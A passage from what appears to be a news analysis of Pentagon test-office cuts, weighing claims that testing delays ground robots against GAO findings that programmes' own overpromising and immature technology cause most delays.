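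The argument is strong, because an average of 12 years is far too long for a ground robot when Russian and Ukrainian units change their drones and jammers within months. Reviewers also tend to count what they can find in files, such as vacant posts and missed deadlines, so an audit of the test office leaves out soldiers wounded while carrying ammunition that a robot could have carried.

GAO has criticised slow delivery for years, but it mostly blames causes other than testing. Programmes promise too much, start with immature technology and bring in testers late. When tests reveal the resulting problems, managers blame the tests for the delay. Cutting testers does not fix unreliable navigation software, and it can mean that people outside the programme learn of the problem later.

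GAO credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by showing how much sooner weapons reached troops as a result. Congress ordered a report on how the changes had affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May.
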